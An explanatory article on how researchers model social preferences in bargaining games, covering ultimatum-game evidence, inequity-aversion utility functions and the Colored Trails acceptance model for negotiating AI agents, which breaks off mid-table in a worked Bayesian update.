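# Learning social preferences and predicting human bids in negotiation with AI agents

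## Bargaining games and the failure of selfish predictions

Social preferences are the concerns people have beyond their own payoff, such as how much someone else gets, whether a division is fair, and how the other person has behaved. Research on learning social preferences tries to infer these concerns from the offers people make, accept and reject, and then uses them to predict a person's next offer or response. Economists have run bargaining experiments of this kind since the early 1980s. Computer scientists joined them about two decades later because they wanted to build programs that negotiate with people, and programs designed on the assumption that people are selfish and make no errors make poor offers.

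Much of the evidence that people do not bargain selfishly comes from the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide with a second player, the responder, who is normally an anonymous stranger. The proposer makes a single offer, which the responder can accept or reject but not counter. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

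### The equilibrium offer and the Nash bargaining offer

Suppose that the sum is ten dollars, that offers come in whole dollars, and that both players care only about money and know this about each other. We can solve the game by reasoning backwards from the last decision. The responder gets nothing by rejecting an offer, and so accepts anything above zero. The proposer knows that an offer of one dollar is therefore as safe as an offer of five, and so offers one and keeps nine. (The responder is indifferent to an offer of zero, so offering nothing is also consistent with the theory.) Game theorists call such a solution a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach.

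The same reasoning applies to games in which the players keep something when talks fail. A player's fallback score is what that player gets without a deal, written F_P for the proposer and F_R for the responder. If the responder accepts an offer o, the proposer gets S_P(o) and the responder gets S_R(o). The equilibrium offer maximizes S_P(o) among offers for which S_R(o) is greater than F_R. Some definitions also allow offers for which S_R(o) equals F_R.

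A second benchmark comes from the mathematician John Nash, who set out several axioms that any reasonable bargain should satisfy and proved that only one deal satisfies them all. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains:

(S_P(o) − F_P) × (S_R(o) − F_R)

With ten dollars to split and fallback scores of zero, the product of the two players' gains is 9 for an offer of one dollar, 24 for four and 25 for five, so the Nash bargaining offer is an even split. If the responder instead keeps two dollars when talks fail, the equilibrium offer rises to three dollars. The Nash bargaining offer rises to six, because the product for an offer of x is now (10 − x) × (x − 2), which peaks at 16 when x is six. Each player then gains four dollars over the fallback. Both benchmarks follow from the payoffs alone and assume no taste for fairness, so researchers compare them with what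 people actually do.

### What people do instead

In ultimatum games, proposers offer far more than the minimum, and responders sometimes turn down money. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 per cent of the sum, and the average rejection rate was 16.2 per cent. In the first experiment, which Werner Güth and two colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26 per cent among 21 participants in the Peruvian Amazon to 51 per cent among 11 in Japan, though these samples are too small to conclude much about either country.

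The average offer, near 40 per cent, is also a crude summary of what proposers do. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis with 96 ultimatum results, reports that most proposers split equally and most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less. The size of offer that responders reject depends on who is playing. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students. Almost half the farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent, and nobody in either group accepted zero.

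Responders seem to judge an offer more by its share of the sum than by its amount. From the studies they pooled, Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that enlarging the sum by 48 per cent lowers the rejection rate as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. The average sum in those studies was about 37 dollars. If a responder is offered 40 per cent of that, enlarging the sum adds about seven dollars to the offer, while raising the share adds 37 cents.

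Evidence from repeated play suggests that responders don't refuse money because they misunderstand the game. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and also more likely to reject low ones. Rejections of low offers should have become rarer if they were beginners' mistakes.

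Proposers' motives are harder to infer. A proposer may offer an even split to be fair or for the selfish reason that a lower offer might be refused. If more than half of responders reject two dollars out of ten, offering two earns the proposer less than four dollars on average, while an even split earns five whenever the responder accepts. To separate these motives, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game, so fairness alone does not generally explain what proposers do. The selfish prediction therefore fails first for responders. Because responders refuse low offers, much of the proposers' apparent generosity is consistent with self-interest.

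### Colored Trails

The ultimatum game shows that the selfish prediction fails, but it is poorly suited to finding out what should replace it. When players divide ten dollars, the total is fixed, so the responder's share determines both the proposer's share and the gap between them. A responder who refuses two dollars may dislike getting so much less than the proposer, want to punish, or follow a rule of thumb about what counts as a decent share. Testing other divisions of the same ten dollars does little to distinguish these explanations.

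*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced a richer game, Colored Trails. Players move pieces across a board of coloured squares towards a goal square. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, and players who lack the right chips can trade for them. The game is meant as a simplified model of joint work, in which colours represent skills or resources and a path across the board represents a task made up of smaller tasks.

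The experiments on social preferences use a small version for two. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), played it on a board of four by four squares in four colours. Each player starts on a random square with four random chips and can see the whole board and the other player's chips. The researchers chose the chips so that a game was likely to be worth playing: at least one player could reach the goal after a trade, and the two could not both reach it without one. The proposer may offer any set of chips in exchange for any set of the responder's. The responder accepts or refuses, and that ends the negotiation. Each player then scores

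- 100 points for reaching the goal,
- 5 points for every chip left over,
- minus 10 points for every square between the player's final position and the goal, counted along rows and columns.

The fallback score is what a player earns with their original chips if the proposer makes no offer or the responder refuses one. Only a player's own result counts towards their score, so any concern for the other player has to come from the person rather than the rules.

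*Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. The proposer is three squares from the goal and lacks a purple chip, and the responder is two squares away and lacks a cyan one. This later version of the game gives 50 points to a player who misses the goal, so without a deal the proposer scores 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 and the responder scores 50 + 20 − 20 = 50. If the proposer swaps a cyan chip for a purple one, both reach the goal, the proposer with one chip left and the responder with two, and they score 105 and 110. (The paper prints 110 and 120, which do not follow from five points a chip.) A selfish proposer would also ask for the responder's two spare chips, which makes the scores 115 and 100. That is the equilibrium offer on this board, and it still leaves the responder 50 points better off than no deal, because the players cannot divide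 the points for reaching the goal as they would a sum of money.

On other boards the equilibrium offer is as mean as in the ultimatum game. Here are the offers from one game that Gal and colleagues report, with the gains worked out:

| Outcome | Proposer's score | Responder's score | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 75 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
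| Equilibrium offer | 180 | 155 | 105 | 5 | 525 |
| Offer a human proposer made | 170 | 170 | 95 | 20 | 1,900 |
| Nash bargaining offer | 150 | 190 | 75 | 40 | 3,000 |

The human proposer offered the deal that left both players with the same score, rather than either benchmark. A computer proposer trained on human play made the same offer, and its responder accepted. The responder who faced the equilibrium offer refused it. The researchers took this as a sign that responders cared about equal outcomes. That is plausible, but a different person answered each offer, and refusing cost the responder only five cents at the experiment's rate of a cent a point.

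Such games are useful for learning because they allow many possible deals. Each of the eight chips either changes hands or stays, so there are at most 2^8 = 256 exchanges. Many of these have the same payoffs, and Gal and colleagues counted between thirty and forty offers with distinct payoffs in a typical game. The responder's gain, the joint gain and the inequality between the players vary somewhat independently across those offers, so a refusal or a choice gives information about which of them mattered. As the 2004 paper points out, earlier models of social preferences came from laboratory choices between two options, each representing a different motive.

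Researchers also wanted a task rather than a longer list of payoffs because a payoff table leaves out how goals, tasks and resources depend on one another. People bargain differently on the Colored Trails board than from a table. Richer simulations, such as robot soccer or the Trading Agent Competition (a contest between trading programs), require so much domain knowledge that when a program fails, its designers cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in its negotiation or its knowledge of the domain. Colored Trails falls between payoff tables and these simulations in complexity. In *Colored Trails*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues expected the game's similarity to real tasks to help results transfer to other domains, but experiments on the board alone cannot confirm this.

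### Predicting the answer and predicting the offer

A round of Colored Trails involves two human decisions, which need different kinds of model. An acceptance model gives the probability that a responder accepts a given offer. It can use as few as four inputs: the two fallback scores and the two scores that the offer would produce. A bid model gives the probability of each offer that a proposer could make. Gal and Pfeffer (2006), in *Predicting People's Bidding Behavior in Negotiation*, contrast the responder's two-way decision with the proposer's choice among many offers, where the probability of any one offer depends on which others were available.

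Bids are harder to predict than acceptance decisions. A blind guess is right about half the time on acceptance and about one time in thirty-five on the exact offer. Bids are also harder to interpret, as the dictator game showed. A responder in a one-shot game knows exactly what each answer will bring, so the answer reflects the responder's own preferences, plus some error. A proposer's offer depends on both preferences and beliefs about what the responder will accept, and a bid model fitted to offers alone can predict well while confusing preferences with beliefs.

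An artificial negotiator that makes offers needs the acceptance model to give probabilities. In the game in the table, the proposer would gain 105 points from the equilibrium offer and 95 from the equal one, so the equilibrium offer is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is more than about nine tenths (95/105) of the equal offer's. If the model only labelled both offers "likely" to be accepted, the negotiator would choose the equilibrium offer even when its chance of acceptance was below that threshold.

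In a single round, a program that receives an offer does not need a bid model, because it can compare the offer with its fallback score. A forecast matters when the program has to act before it sees the bid. Gal and Pfeffer give the example of the supply-chain contest in the Trading Agent Competition, where programs compete to supply computers and cannot see one another's bids. To win a contract without giving up more revenue than necessary, a program has to estimate what its rivals will ask. A program can also use a bid model in reverse to infer, from a winning bid, the likely features of what the bidder was offering, and then adjust its own next bid.

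## Utility functions that include other people's payoffs

A responder who refuses two dollars out of ten behaves as if something besides money mattered. To predict such refusals, researchers have to express that something as a formula, called a social utility function. It scores each outcome using both players' payoffs, and the person prefers the outcome with the higher score. The formulas in this section deal with final payoffs and mostly leave out how those payoffs came about, so they capture a wish to punish a greedy proposer only indirectly. Below, x_i is the payoff of the person whose preferences we are describing, and x_j is the other player's.

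### Inequity aversion

The most influential formula comes from two economists. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed that some people are selfish and that others dislike unequal outcomes. For two players the utility function is

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

A person who is behind loses α units of utility for every dollar of the gap, and a person who is ahead loses β units. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is between zero and one.

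Both weights determine how much money a person will give up to reduce inequality. Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, the same person would throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt think implausible. α has no such upper limit. A person who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is two dollars when α is 1 and 1.25 dollars when α is 4.

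In a ten-dollar ultimatum game, a responder who accepts s dollars, where s is less than half, ends up behind by 10 − 2s. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and so has a utility of zero. The responder accepts if s − α(10 − 2s) is at least zero, that is, if

s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

The lowest acceptable offer is 2.50 dollars when α is 0.5, 3.33 dollars when α is 1 and 4.44 dollars when α is 4. It approaches five dollars as α grows but never reaches it, so nobody with these preferences refuses an even split.

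For the proposer, β matters most. A proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half even with no fear of refusal. One whose β is lower wants to keep as much as the responder will allow, and usually has to guess how much that is. Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A wholly selfish proposer who knows this mix faces the following choice:

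| Offer (dollars) | Responders who accept | Proposer's expected earnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| 2.50 | 60% | 4.50 |
| 3.33 | 90% | 6.00 |
| 4.44 | 100% | 5.56 |

The best offer is a third of the sum, although this proposer does not care about fairness at all.

The same preferences can also produce very unequal outcomes. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries in which nine proposers competed and one responder could accept only the highest offer. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder gets everything in any equilibrium, whatever the players' values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by outbidding the rest. Selfish-looking behaviour in a competitive market is therefore poor evidence of how the same people would respond to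 an offer made in private.

In the dictator game, the theory predicts that a dictator will give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, because the penalties are linear. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 per cent of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that these data refute the prediction. They propose a curved penalty, under which each further dollar of advantage reduces utility more than the last, but they keep linear penalties elsewhere because the model is easier to solve that way.

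### Shares, totals and angles

Fehr and Schmidt's formula has a forerunner in work on disputes. In 1989 George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. As Gal and colleagues summarise the work, the best-fitting formula had a term for the person's own payoff and separate terms for being ahead and being behind:

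U_i = a × x_i + g(x_i − x_j) when ahead, and a × x_i + h(x_j − x_i) when behind

People strongly preferred equal outcomes to ones in which the other person earned more. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, though less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt based their assumption that α is at least as large as β on this result.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in a theory published in 2000, replaced the gap between the payoffs with a share. A person cares about x_i and about the fraction of the total that it makes up, and for any given x_i likes an equal fraction best. A simple version for two players is

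U_i = a × x_i − (b/2) × (x_i / (x_i + x_j) − 1/2)²

where the fraction counts as one half if nobody gets anything. Whether people look at gaps or shares makes a difference when the stakes change. If every payoff is ten times larger, every term in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is too, and a responder with an α of 0.5 still insists on a quarter of the sum. In the share version only the first term grows. With a = 1 and b = 80, a responder insists on 2.50 dollars out of ten but only 7.29 dollars out of a hundred. In the pooled ultimatum experiments, enlarging the sum by 48 per cent had the same effect as about one percentage point of share. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies no effect, and the share version with these weights implies about three points. The evidence is closer to Fehr and Schmidt here, although other values of a and b would give other answers.

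Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) wrote utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight on the other player that depends on who is ahead:

U_i = (1 − ρ) × x_i + ρ × x_j when ahead, and (1 − σ) × x_i + σ × x_j when behind

This is Fehr and Schmidt's function in another notation, with ρ = β and σ = −α. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt, Charness and Rabin allow a positive σ, which describes people who would help a better-off player because it raises the total payoff. Such a person would accept any offer in an ultimatum game, since they put positive weight on both payoffs. To explain refusals, Charness and Rabin need a further term that lowers the weight on the payoff of a player who has behaved badly.

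Once researchers drop the restrictions on α and β, the signs of the two weights distinguish several kinds of people. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, interpret them as follows:

| α (behind) | β (ahead) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Inequity aversion |
| Negative | Positive | Concern for efficiency: the other player's gains are always welcome |
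| Positive | Negative | Spite: the other player's gains are always unwelcome |
| Negative | Negative | Inequality seeking |

Psychologists have a simpler measure, social value orientation, which expresses the trade-off as an angle θ:

U_i = cos θ × x_i + sin θ × x_j

At zero degrees a person cares only about their own payoff. At 45 degrees they weight both payoffs equally, and at −45 degrees they value the other player losing a dollar as much as gaining one themselves. The angle is the same whether the person is ahead or behind, so the formula can describe generosity and rivalry but not a preference for equality itself.

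### The four features in Colored Trails

The Colored Trails researchers did not adopt any of these functions. They described each offer by four features and let the data determine how much each one mattered. With S for a player's score under the deal and F for the fallback score, as before, the features are:

- Individual benefit: S_R − F_R
- Aggregate benefit: (S_R + S_P) − (F_R + F_P)
- Advantage of outcome: S_R − S_P
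- Advantage of trade: (S_R − F_R) − (S_P − F_P)

Individual benefit represents self-interest, and aggregate benefit represents concern about the pair's joint welfare. The other two features measure inequality in the final scores and inequality in the gains. The responder's utility is a weighted sum of all four features, and a utility of zero means the responder is indifferent between the deal and no deal. Each type of responder has its own weights, which the researchers learn from people's responses.

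The trade of a cyan chip for a purple one, described in the previous section, shows how the features work. It raises the proposer's score from 40 to 105 and the responder's from 50 to 110. The feature values that Gal and colleagues state in the 2010 article do not all follow from these scores, or from the misprinted ones:

| Feature | From the scoring rule | From the printed scores | As stated in the article |
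|---|---|---|---|
| Individual benefit | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Aggregate benefit | 125 | 140 | 130 |
| Advantage of outcome | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Advantage of trade | −5 | 0 | 10 |

The stated values are calculated as if the proposer gained 60 points, but a rise from 40 to 110 is a gain of 70. (The article also misprints the formula for advantage of trade, with the same term on both sides of the minus sign, so the version above is from the 2004 paper.) The correct figures show why the researchers wanted two measures of inequality. The responder finishes five points ahead of the proposer but gains five points less from the trade, so who did better depends on whether one compares final scores or gains.

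The features overlap. Aggregate benefit is the sum of the two players' gains and advantage of trade is the difference between them, so adding these two features always gives twice the individual benefit (here, 125 − 5 = 2 × 60). Different weights can therefore describe the same responder. Under these formulas, a weight of 2 on individual benefit alone gives every offer the same utility as a weight of 1 on each of the other two features. This overlap doesn't affect predictions, but it means that a large weight on aggregate benefit, by itself, is weak evidence that a person cares about joint welfare.

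Both inequality features are also linear, unlike Fehr and Schmidt's function. If the responder's own score stays fixed, an extra point for the proposer changes the responder's utility by the same amount whether the responder is ahead or behind. A positive weight on advantage of outcome therefore means that the responder wants to be as far ahead as possible. Gal and colleagues say this in the 2004 paper, although they introduce the features with a discussion of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt's function has a kink where the payoffs are equal. If a player's own payoff is fixed, that player's utility is highest at this point and falls on either side.

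The two forms can disagree about a real offer. In the game tabulated in the previous section, the equilibrium offer would have raised the responder's score from 150 to 155 and the proposer's from 75 to 180, taking the responder from 75 points ahead to 25 behind. Advantage of trade is −100 and advantage of outcome is −25, so both features count against the deal for a responder who likes to be ahead. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, the decision depends on β, which measures how much the responder dislikes being ahead. For a responder with an α of 1, the deal is worth 155 − 25 = 130. If β is 0, refusing is worth the full 150, so the responder refuses. If β is 0.6, refusing is worth only 150 − 45 = 105, so the responder accepts. The person who faced this offer refused it, but that fits both a wish to be ahead and inequity aversion with a low β, so this refusal alone can't settle which form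 is right.

### How large the weights are

Fehr and Schmidt chose their mix of types to fit published ultimatum results, rather than estimating it. They then checked whether the same mix roughly fitted market games and public-good games, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund. In *Experimental economics*, the game theorists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked (2010) objected to this procedure and made the theory a case study in why experimenters should tighten their standards. They complained that more than one mix of types fits the ultimatum data, and that Fehr and Schmidt felt free to change the mix when they had new data to explain.

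Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the mix was unique and had themselves called the test "rather crude". Their later papers, on contracts between employers and workers, did use different values. They explained that four types made those games very tedious to solve and that the papers were not meant to test the theory. They also pointed out that all three contract papers used the same simplified mix, an odd choice for anyone fitting parameters to each data set. In a short rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked wrote that Fehr and Schmidt had not challenged any of their factual claims, and that the only question was whether it is scientific to proceed in this way.

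The change of mix matters for forecasting responses. In the simplified version, 60 per cent of people have an α of 0, and the other 40 per cent have an α of 2 and insist on at least four dollars out of ten. This implies that 60 per cent of responders accept an offer of two dollars, whereas the original mix implies 30 per cent. Most responders actually refuse offers of a fifth or less, so only the original mix is close. The simplified version did better on the contracts it was meant for, but not uniformly. In one experiment it predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 15.0 and 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 when employers paid 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt can fairly say that the simplification served its purpose, but it would be a poor model of which offers people accept.

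Many researchers have since estimated the weights from people's choices. Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average for α is 0.467, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average for β is 0.331, and the corresponding range is 0.266 to 0.396. A responder with the average α would insist on at least 2.41 dollars out of ten. Correcting for possible publication bias lowers α to 0.340 and raises β to 0.400, though Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias.

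Estimates vary widely around these averages. The median estimate of α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates are zero or negative. Being behind mattered more than being ahead in only about 40 per cent of the cases where researchers estimated both weights, which contradicts one of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. People within a single study also differ. Nunnari and Pozzi cite Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk, who divide participants into three types. Two of the types, together 88 per cent of the sample, have slightly negative values of α (−0.159 and −0.065), and the remaining 12 per cent have an α of 0.437. The average of −0.042 would suggest that nobody minds being behind. Even so, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude in a literature review that purely selfish people are a minority.

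The estimates also depend on the task. The average α is 0.63 when researchers infer it from games in which both players make decisions, but 0.12 when they infer it from one person's choices between fixed allocations. The average β is lower in games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). Nunnari and Pozzi attribute the difference in α to the fact that, in games, it reflects a desire to answer unkind treatment as well as a dislike of being behind. A responder with an α of 0.63 would insist on at least $2.79 out of $10, while one with an α of 0.12 would insist on at least $0.97. A negotiator that took its weights from the allocation tasks would therefore make low offers and meet far more refusals than it predicted.

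### Whether one person's weights hold across games

If α and β describe a person, then values measured in one game should predict what that person does in another. Fehr and Schmidt called this one of the most interesting tests of their theory. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) ran the test with 72 people, who played four games with 20 dollars at stake in each and got no feedback until the end. In an ultimatum game, participants accepted or refused every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 20, and the lowest offer a person accepted gave their α. To measure β, a modified dictator game offered participants two options for every x from 0 to 20: they could keep 20 dollars and leave the other player nothing, or both players could get x dollars. Someone who switches to the equal payment at x dollars has a β of about 1 − x/20. On average, participants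 switched at roughly 11 dollars, which gives a β of 0.45.

The researchers excluded eleven people whose answers were too inconsistent to show a clear switching point. They used the weights of the other 61 to predict choices in a public-good game and in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or profit at the other's expense. The model predicted the overall distribution of choices fairly well but explained very little of who chose what. In the 2011 published version, Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives correlate only weakly within a person. Part of this weakness may be noise, since each participant played each game only once.

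More recent evidence also supports the theory at the group level. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) studied a trust game in which one player can entrust money to another, who then shares it or keeps it. Doubling the first player's initial allocation cut the frequency of sharing from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, as expected if people dislike having less than others.

The individual-level failure matters less when a program meets a stranger once, because the program needs the spread of types among people playing that particular game, which it can estimate from other players' responses. If a program used a person's α from an ultimatum game to forecast their behavior in a different kind of negotiation, there would be little reason to trust the forecast.

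## Learning people's social preferences from their responses

An AI agent negotiating with a stranger has no record of that person's choices, but it can use other people's choices in the same kind of game. In 2004, Gal and colleagues recorded how people responded to offers in Colored Trails. They used these responses to estimate how much weight people give to the four features of an offer and how much those weights vary between responders.

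### The acceptance model

Gal and colleagues ran two sessions with 16 people each. Everyone played 12 rounds, the board changed from game to game, and nobody met the same person twice in the same role. Each of the 192 games had one responder, so the average participant responded about six times, which is too few to estimate four weights for each person. A single set of weights for everyone would fit many people badly. The researchers compromised by assuming a few types of responder, each with its own weights.

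They rescaled the four features (individual benefit, aggregate benefit, advantage of outcome and advantage of trade) so that the smallest value of each became −1 and the largest became 1, which speeds up learning. The utility u_t(x) of an offer x to a responder of type t is the weighted sum of the rescaled features. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept | x, t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u_t(x)))

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, gives a probability of 50 per cent at a utility of zero, 73 per cent at 1 and 95 per cent at 3. It is the simplest case of the softmax choice rule, which makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its utility. Refusing has a utility of zero, whose exponential is 1, so the probability of accepting is e^u / (e^u + 1), which is equivalent to the sigmoid.

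The curve allows for mistakes and for small differences between a person and their type. It also means the size of the weights reflects how consistent people are. Doubling every weight leaves the responder's preferences unchanged but raises a 73 per cent chance of acceptance to 88 per cent.

The negotiator does not observe the responder's type. Its forecast is therefore an average over the types, weighted by their shares P(t) of the population:

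P(accept | x) = Σ_t P(t) × P(accept | x, t)

### Fitting the types and their weights

If the researchers had known which type produced each response, they could have fitted each type's weights separately. If they had known the weights, they could have worked out which type probably produced each response. They knew neither, so they used a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems:

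1. For each game d, compute the probability that each type produced the response y_d. This is P(t | d) = P(t) × P(y_d | x_d, t), divided by the sum of the same product over all types.
2. Set each type's share P(t) to the average of these probabilities over all games.
3. Adjust each type's weights to make the recorded responses more probable, then return to the first step.

The adjustment to the weight of type t on feature j is

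w_tj ← w_tj + η × Σ_d P(t | d) × (y_d − p_td) × x_dj

Here y_d is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, p_td is the probability of acceptance under type t's current weights, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the current weights give an offer a 70 per cent chance of acceptance. If the responder accepts, the bracket is 0.3, and the weights on every positive feature rise slightly. If the responder refuses, the bracket is −0.7, and the same weights fall by more, because refusal was less likely. Each game counts towards a type's weights in proportion to the probability that this type produced the response.

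The 2004 paper and the 2010 article by Gal and colleagues both print 1 − P(y_d | t), one minus the probability of the response the person actually gave, in place of y_d − p_td. The two are equal for acceptances, but for refusals the printed term is +p_td where it should be −p_td. A program that followed the printed rule would raise its predicted probability that people accept an offer each time somebody refused it. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but anyone who rebuilds the method needs to use y_d − p_td.

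Gal and colleagues stopped when further adjustment no longer improved predictions for games they had held back, which happened after about 20 passes through the data. A procedure of this kind can settle on different answers from different starting points. For the single-type model they started from random weights. For the models with more types they gave each type a high initial weight on particular features, such as aggregate benefit. They obtained the following weights:

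| Model | Share | Individual benefit | Aggregate benefit | Advantage of outcome | Advantage of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.42 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Two types: outcome-focused | 0.36 | 3.00 | 5.13 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| Two types: trade-focused | 0.63 | 3.13 | 4.95 | 0.47 | 3.30 |

The labels for the two types are descriptive and do not come from the papers. When the researchers allowed a third type, its share shrank to almost nothing and the other two hardly changed, so they kept two. They judged the result by how much an agent earned when it used it to choose offers. They did not publish figures on how often a model with one type or two correctly predicted a new response.

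### Why the weights are hard to read as motives

Gal and colleagues described the same responder weights in two different ways, and the weights are compatible with either description. In 2004 they called the single-type responder "highly competitive", someone who cares only about her own outcome and would hurt the other player to do better. In 2010 they described a responder with the same weights as caring about both players' outcomes, while also liking to do better than the proposer.

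To see why, write g_R and g_P for the two players' gains over their fallback scores. On the original scale, before any rescaling, the four-feature utility simplifies to

u = (w_IB + w_AB + w_AO + w_AT) × g_R + (w_AB − w_AO − w_AT) × g_P + w_AO × (F_R − F_P)

where the subscripts are the initials of the features. Four weights produce only three effects: one for the responder's gain, one for the proposer's gain, and one for how far ahead the responder was before the offer. This follows from the identity in the previous section, that aggregate benefit plus advantage of trade is twice individual benefit. On the original scale, the weights (7.00, 5.42, 0.40, 4.00) would therefore be indistinguishable from (0, 8.92, 0.40, 7.50), which gives individual benefit no weight of its own. They would also be indistinguishable from (17.84, 0, 0.40, −1.42), which gives none to joint benefit.

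Rescaling changes this, though it doesn't help much. Let m be the midpoint of a feature's range and h half its width, so that the rescaled feature is z = (x − m) / h. The identity becomes

h_AB × z_AB + h_AT × z_AT − 2 × h_IB × z_IB = 2 × m_IB − m_AB − m_AT

Because the right-hand side is the same for every offer, shifting the weights in these proportions adds the same amount to every offer's utility, as an intercept does in an ordinary regression (the model has no other intercept). The data can now be used to choose between these sets of weights, but only based on how readily people accept offers in general, not on how they trade one motive against another. If the right-hand side is zero, the data cannot distinguish between the sets at all.

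The rescaled weights also have no common unit. A weight of 5.42 on aggregate benefit is the utility of moving half the width of that feature's range, whatever the width was in points. To find out whether the responder wants the proposer to gain, one has to divide each weight by its feature's half-width before combining them, and Gal and colleagues do not report the ranges. Two assumptions about them give opposite answers:

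| Responder | Weight on the proposer's gain if all ranges are equally wide | If the range of aggregate benefit is twice as wide as the others |
|---|---|---|
| One type | 1.02 | −1.69 |
| Outcome-focused | 0.06 | −2.51 |
| Trade-focused | 1.18 | −1.30 |

With equal ranges, the single-type responder mildly favours the proposer, weighting the proposer's gain about 6 per cent as heavily as the responder's own (1.02 against 16.82). With the wider range for aggregate benefit, the same responder would accept a smaller gain to make the proposer worse off. The two types differ mainly in the weight on F_R − F_P, the responder's head start. Outcome-focused responders accept more readily when they are already ahead. They may enjoy leading, or they may mind a poor trade less when their fallback score is high.

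This matters when researchers want to explain the behaviour or use the weights in another game, but it doesn't harm predictions for similar boards. Gal and colleagues expected their learned models to apply immediately to other games in which the same social preferences matter. But the weights depend on the ranges of the boards they were estimated from, so a new game would need at least the original scaling, and probably new estimates.

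Better features would remove part of the ambiguity. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, describe the same problem in a simpler function, with terms for a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff and the difference between them. Changing the weights on the two payoffs can cancel any weight on the difference. It cannot cancel separate terms for being ahead and being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because those terms put a kink where the payoffs are equal, and a weighted sum of the two payoffs has no kink.

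### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. They start from a record of someone's actions, often in a long sequence of decisions, and look for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. According to Gal and colleagues, the earlier methods differed from theirs by defining utility by the outcomes of the game, without social factors, and by assuming that people always choose the action with the highest utility.

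That second assumption has a practical advantage. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that a model is easier to learn if the person always does the same thing in the same situation, but such a model cannot allow for mistakes. The two approaches are otherwise fairly similar. A social utility function is a reward function that includes somebody else's payoff, and a researcher can combine inverse reinforcement learning with a softmax rule. A responder in one-shot Colored Trails is unusually easy to model because the response ends the negotiation, so the researcher need not work out how each action would affect later ones.

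Inverse reinforcement learning has its own identifiability problem. A reward that is the same for every outcome makes every action optimal, so it can explain any behaviour. If the model allows for mistakes through a softmax rule, a constant reward implies that people choose at random, which can be ruled out from the data. Allowing for mistakes does not solve the problem of features that duplicate one another, as the four in Colored Trails do.

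### From a population to one person

The shares of the two types in the population are the starting probabilities that a particular responder is of each type. After the responder answers an offer, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities. Each type's new probability is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by the probability that someone of that type would give that answer.

Take an offer whose rescaled features are 0.2 for individual benefit, 0.3 for aggregate benefit, −0.6 for advantage of outcome and 0.1 for advantage of trade. It is slightly above the middle of the range on three features but leaves the responder well behind the proposer. Under the published weights its utility is −0.58 for an outcome-focused responder and 2.16 for a trade-focused one. Suppose the responder refuses it:

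| Step | Outcome-focused | Trade-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the type before the response | 0.36 | 0.63 |
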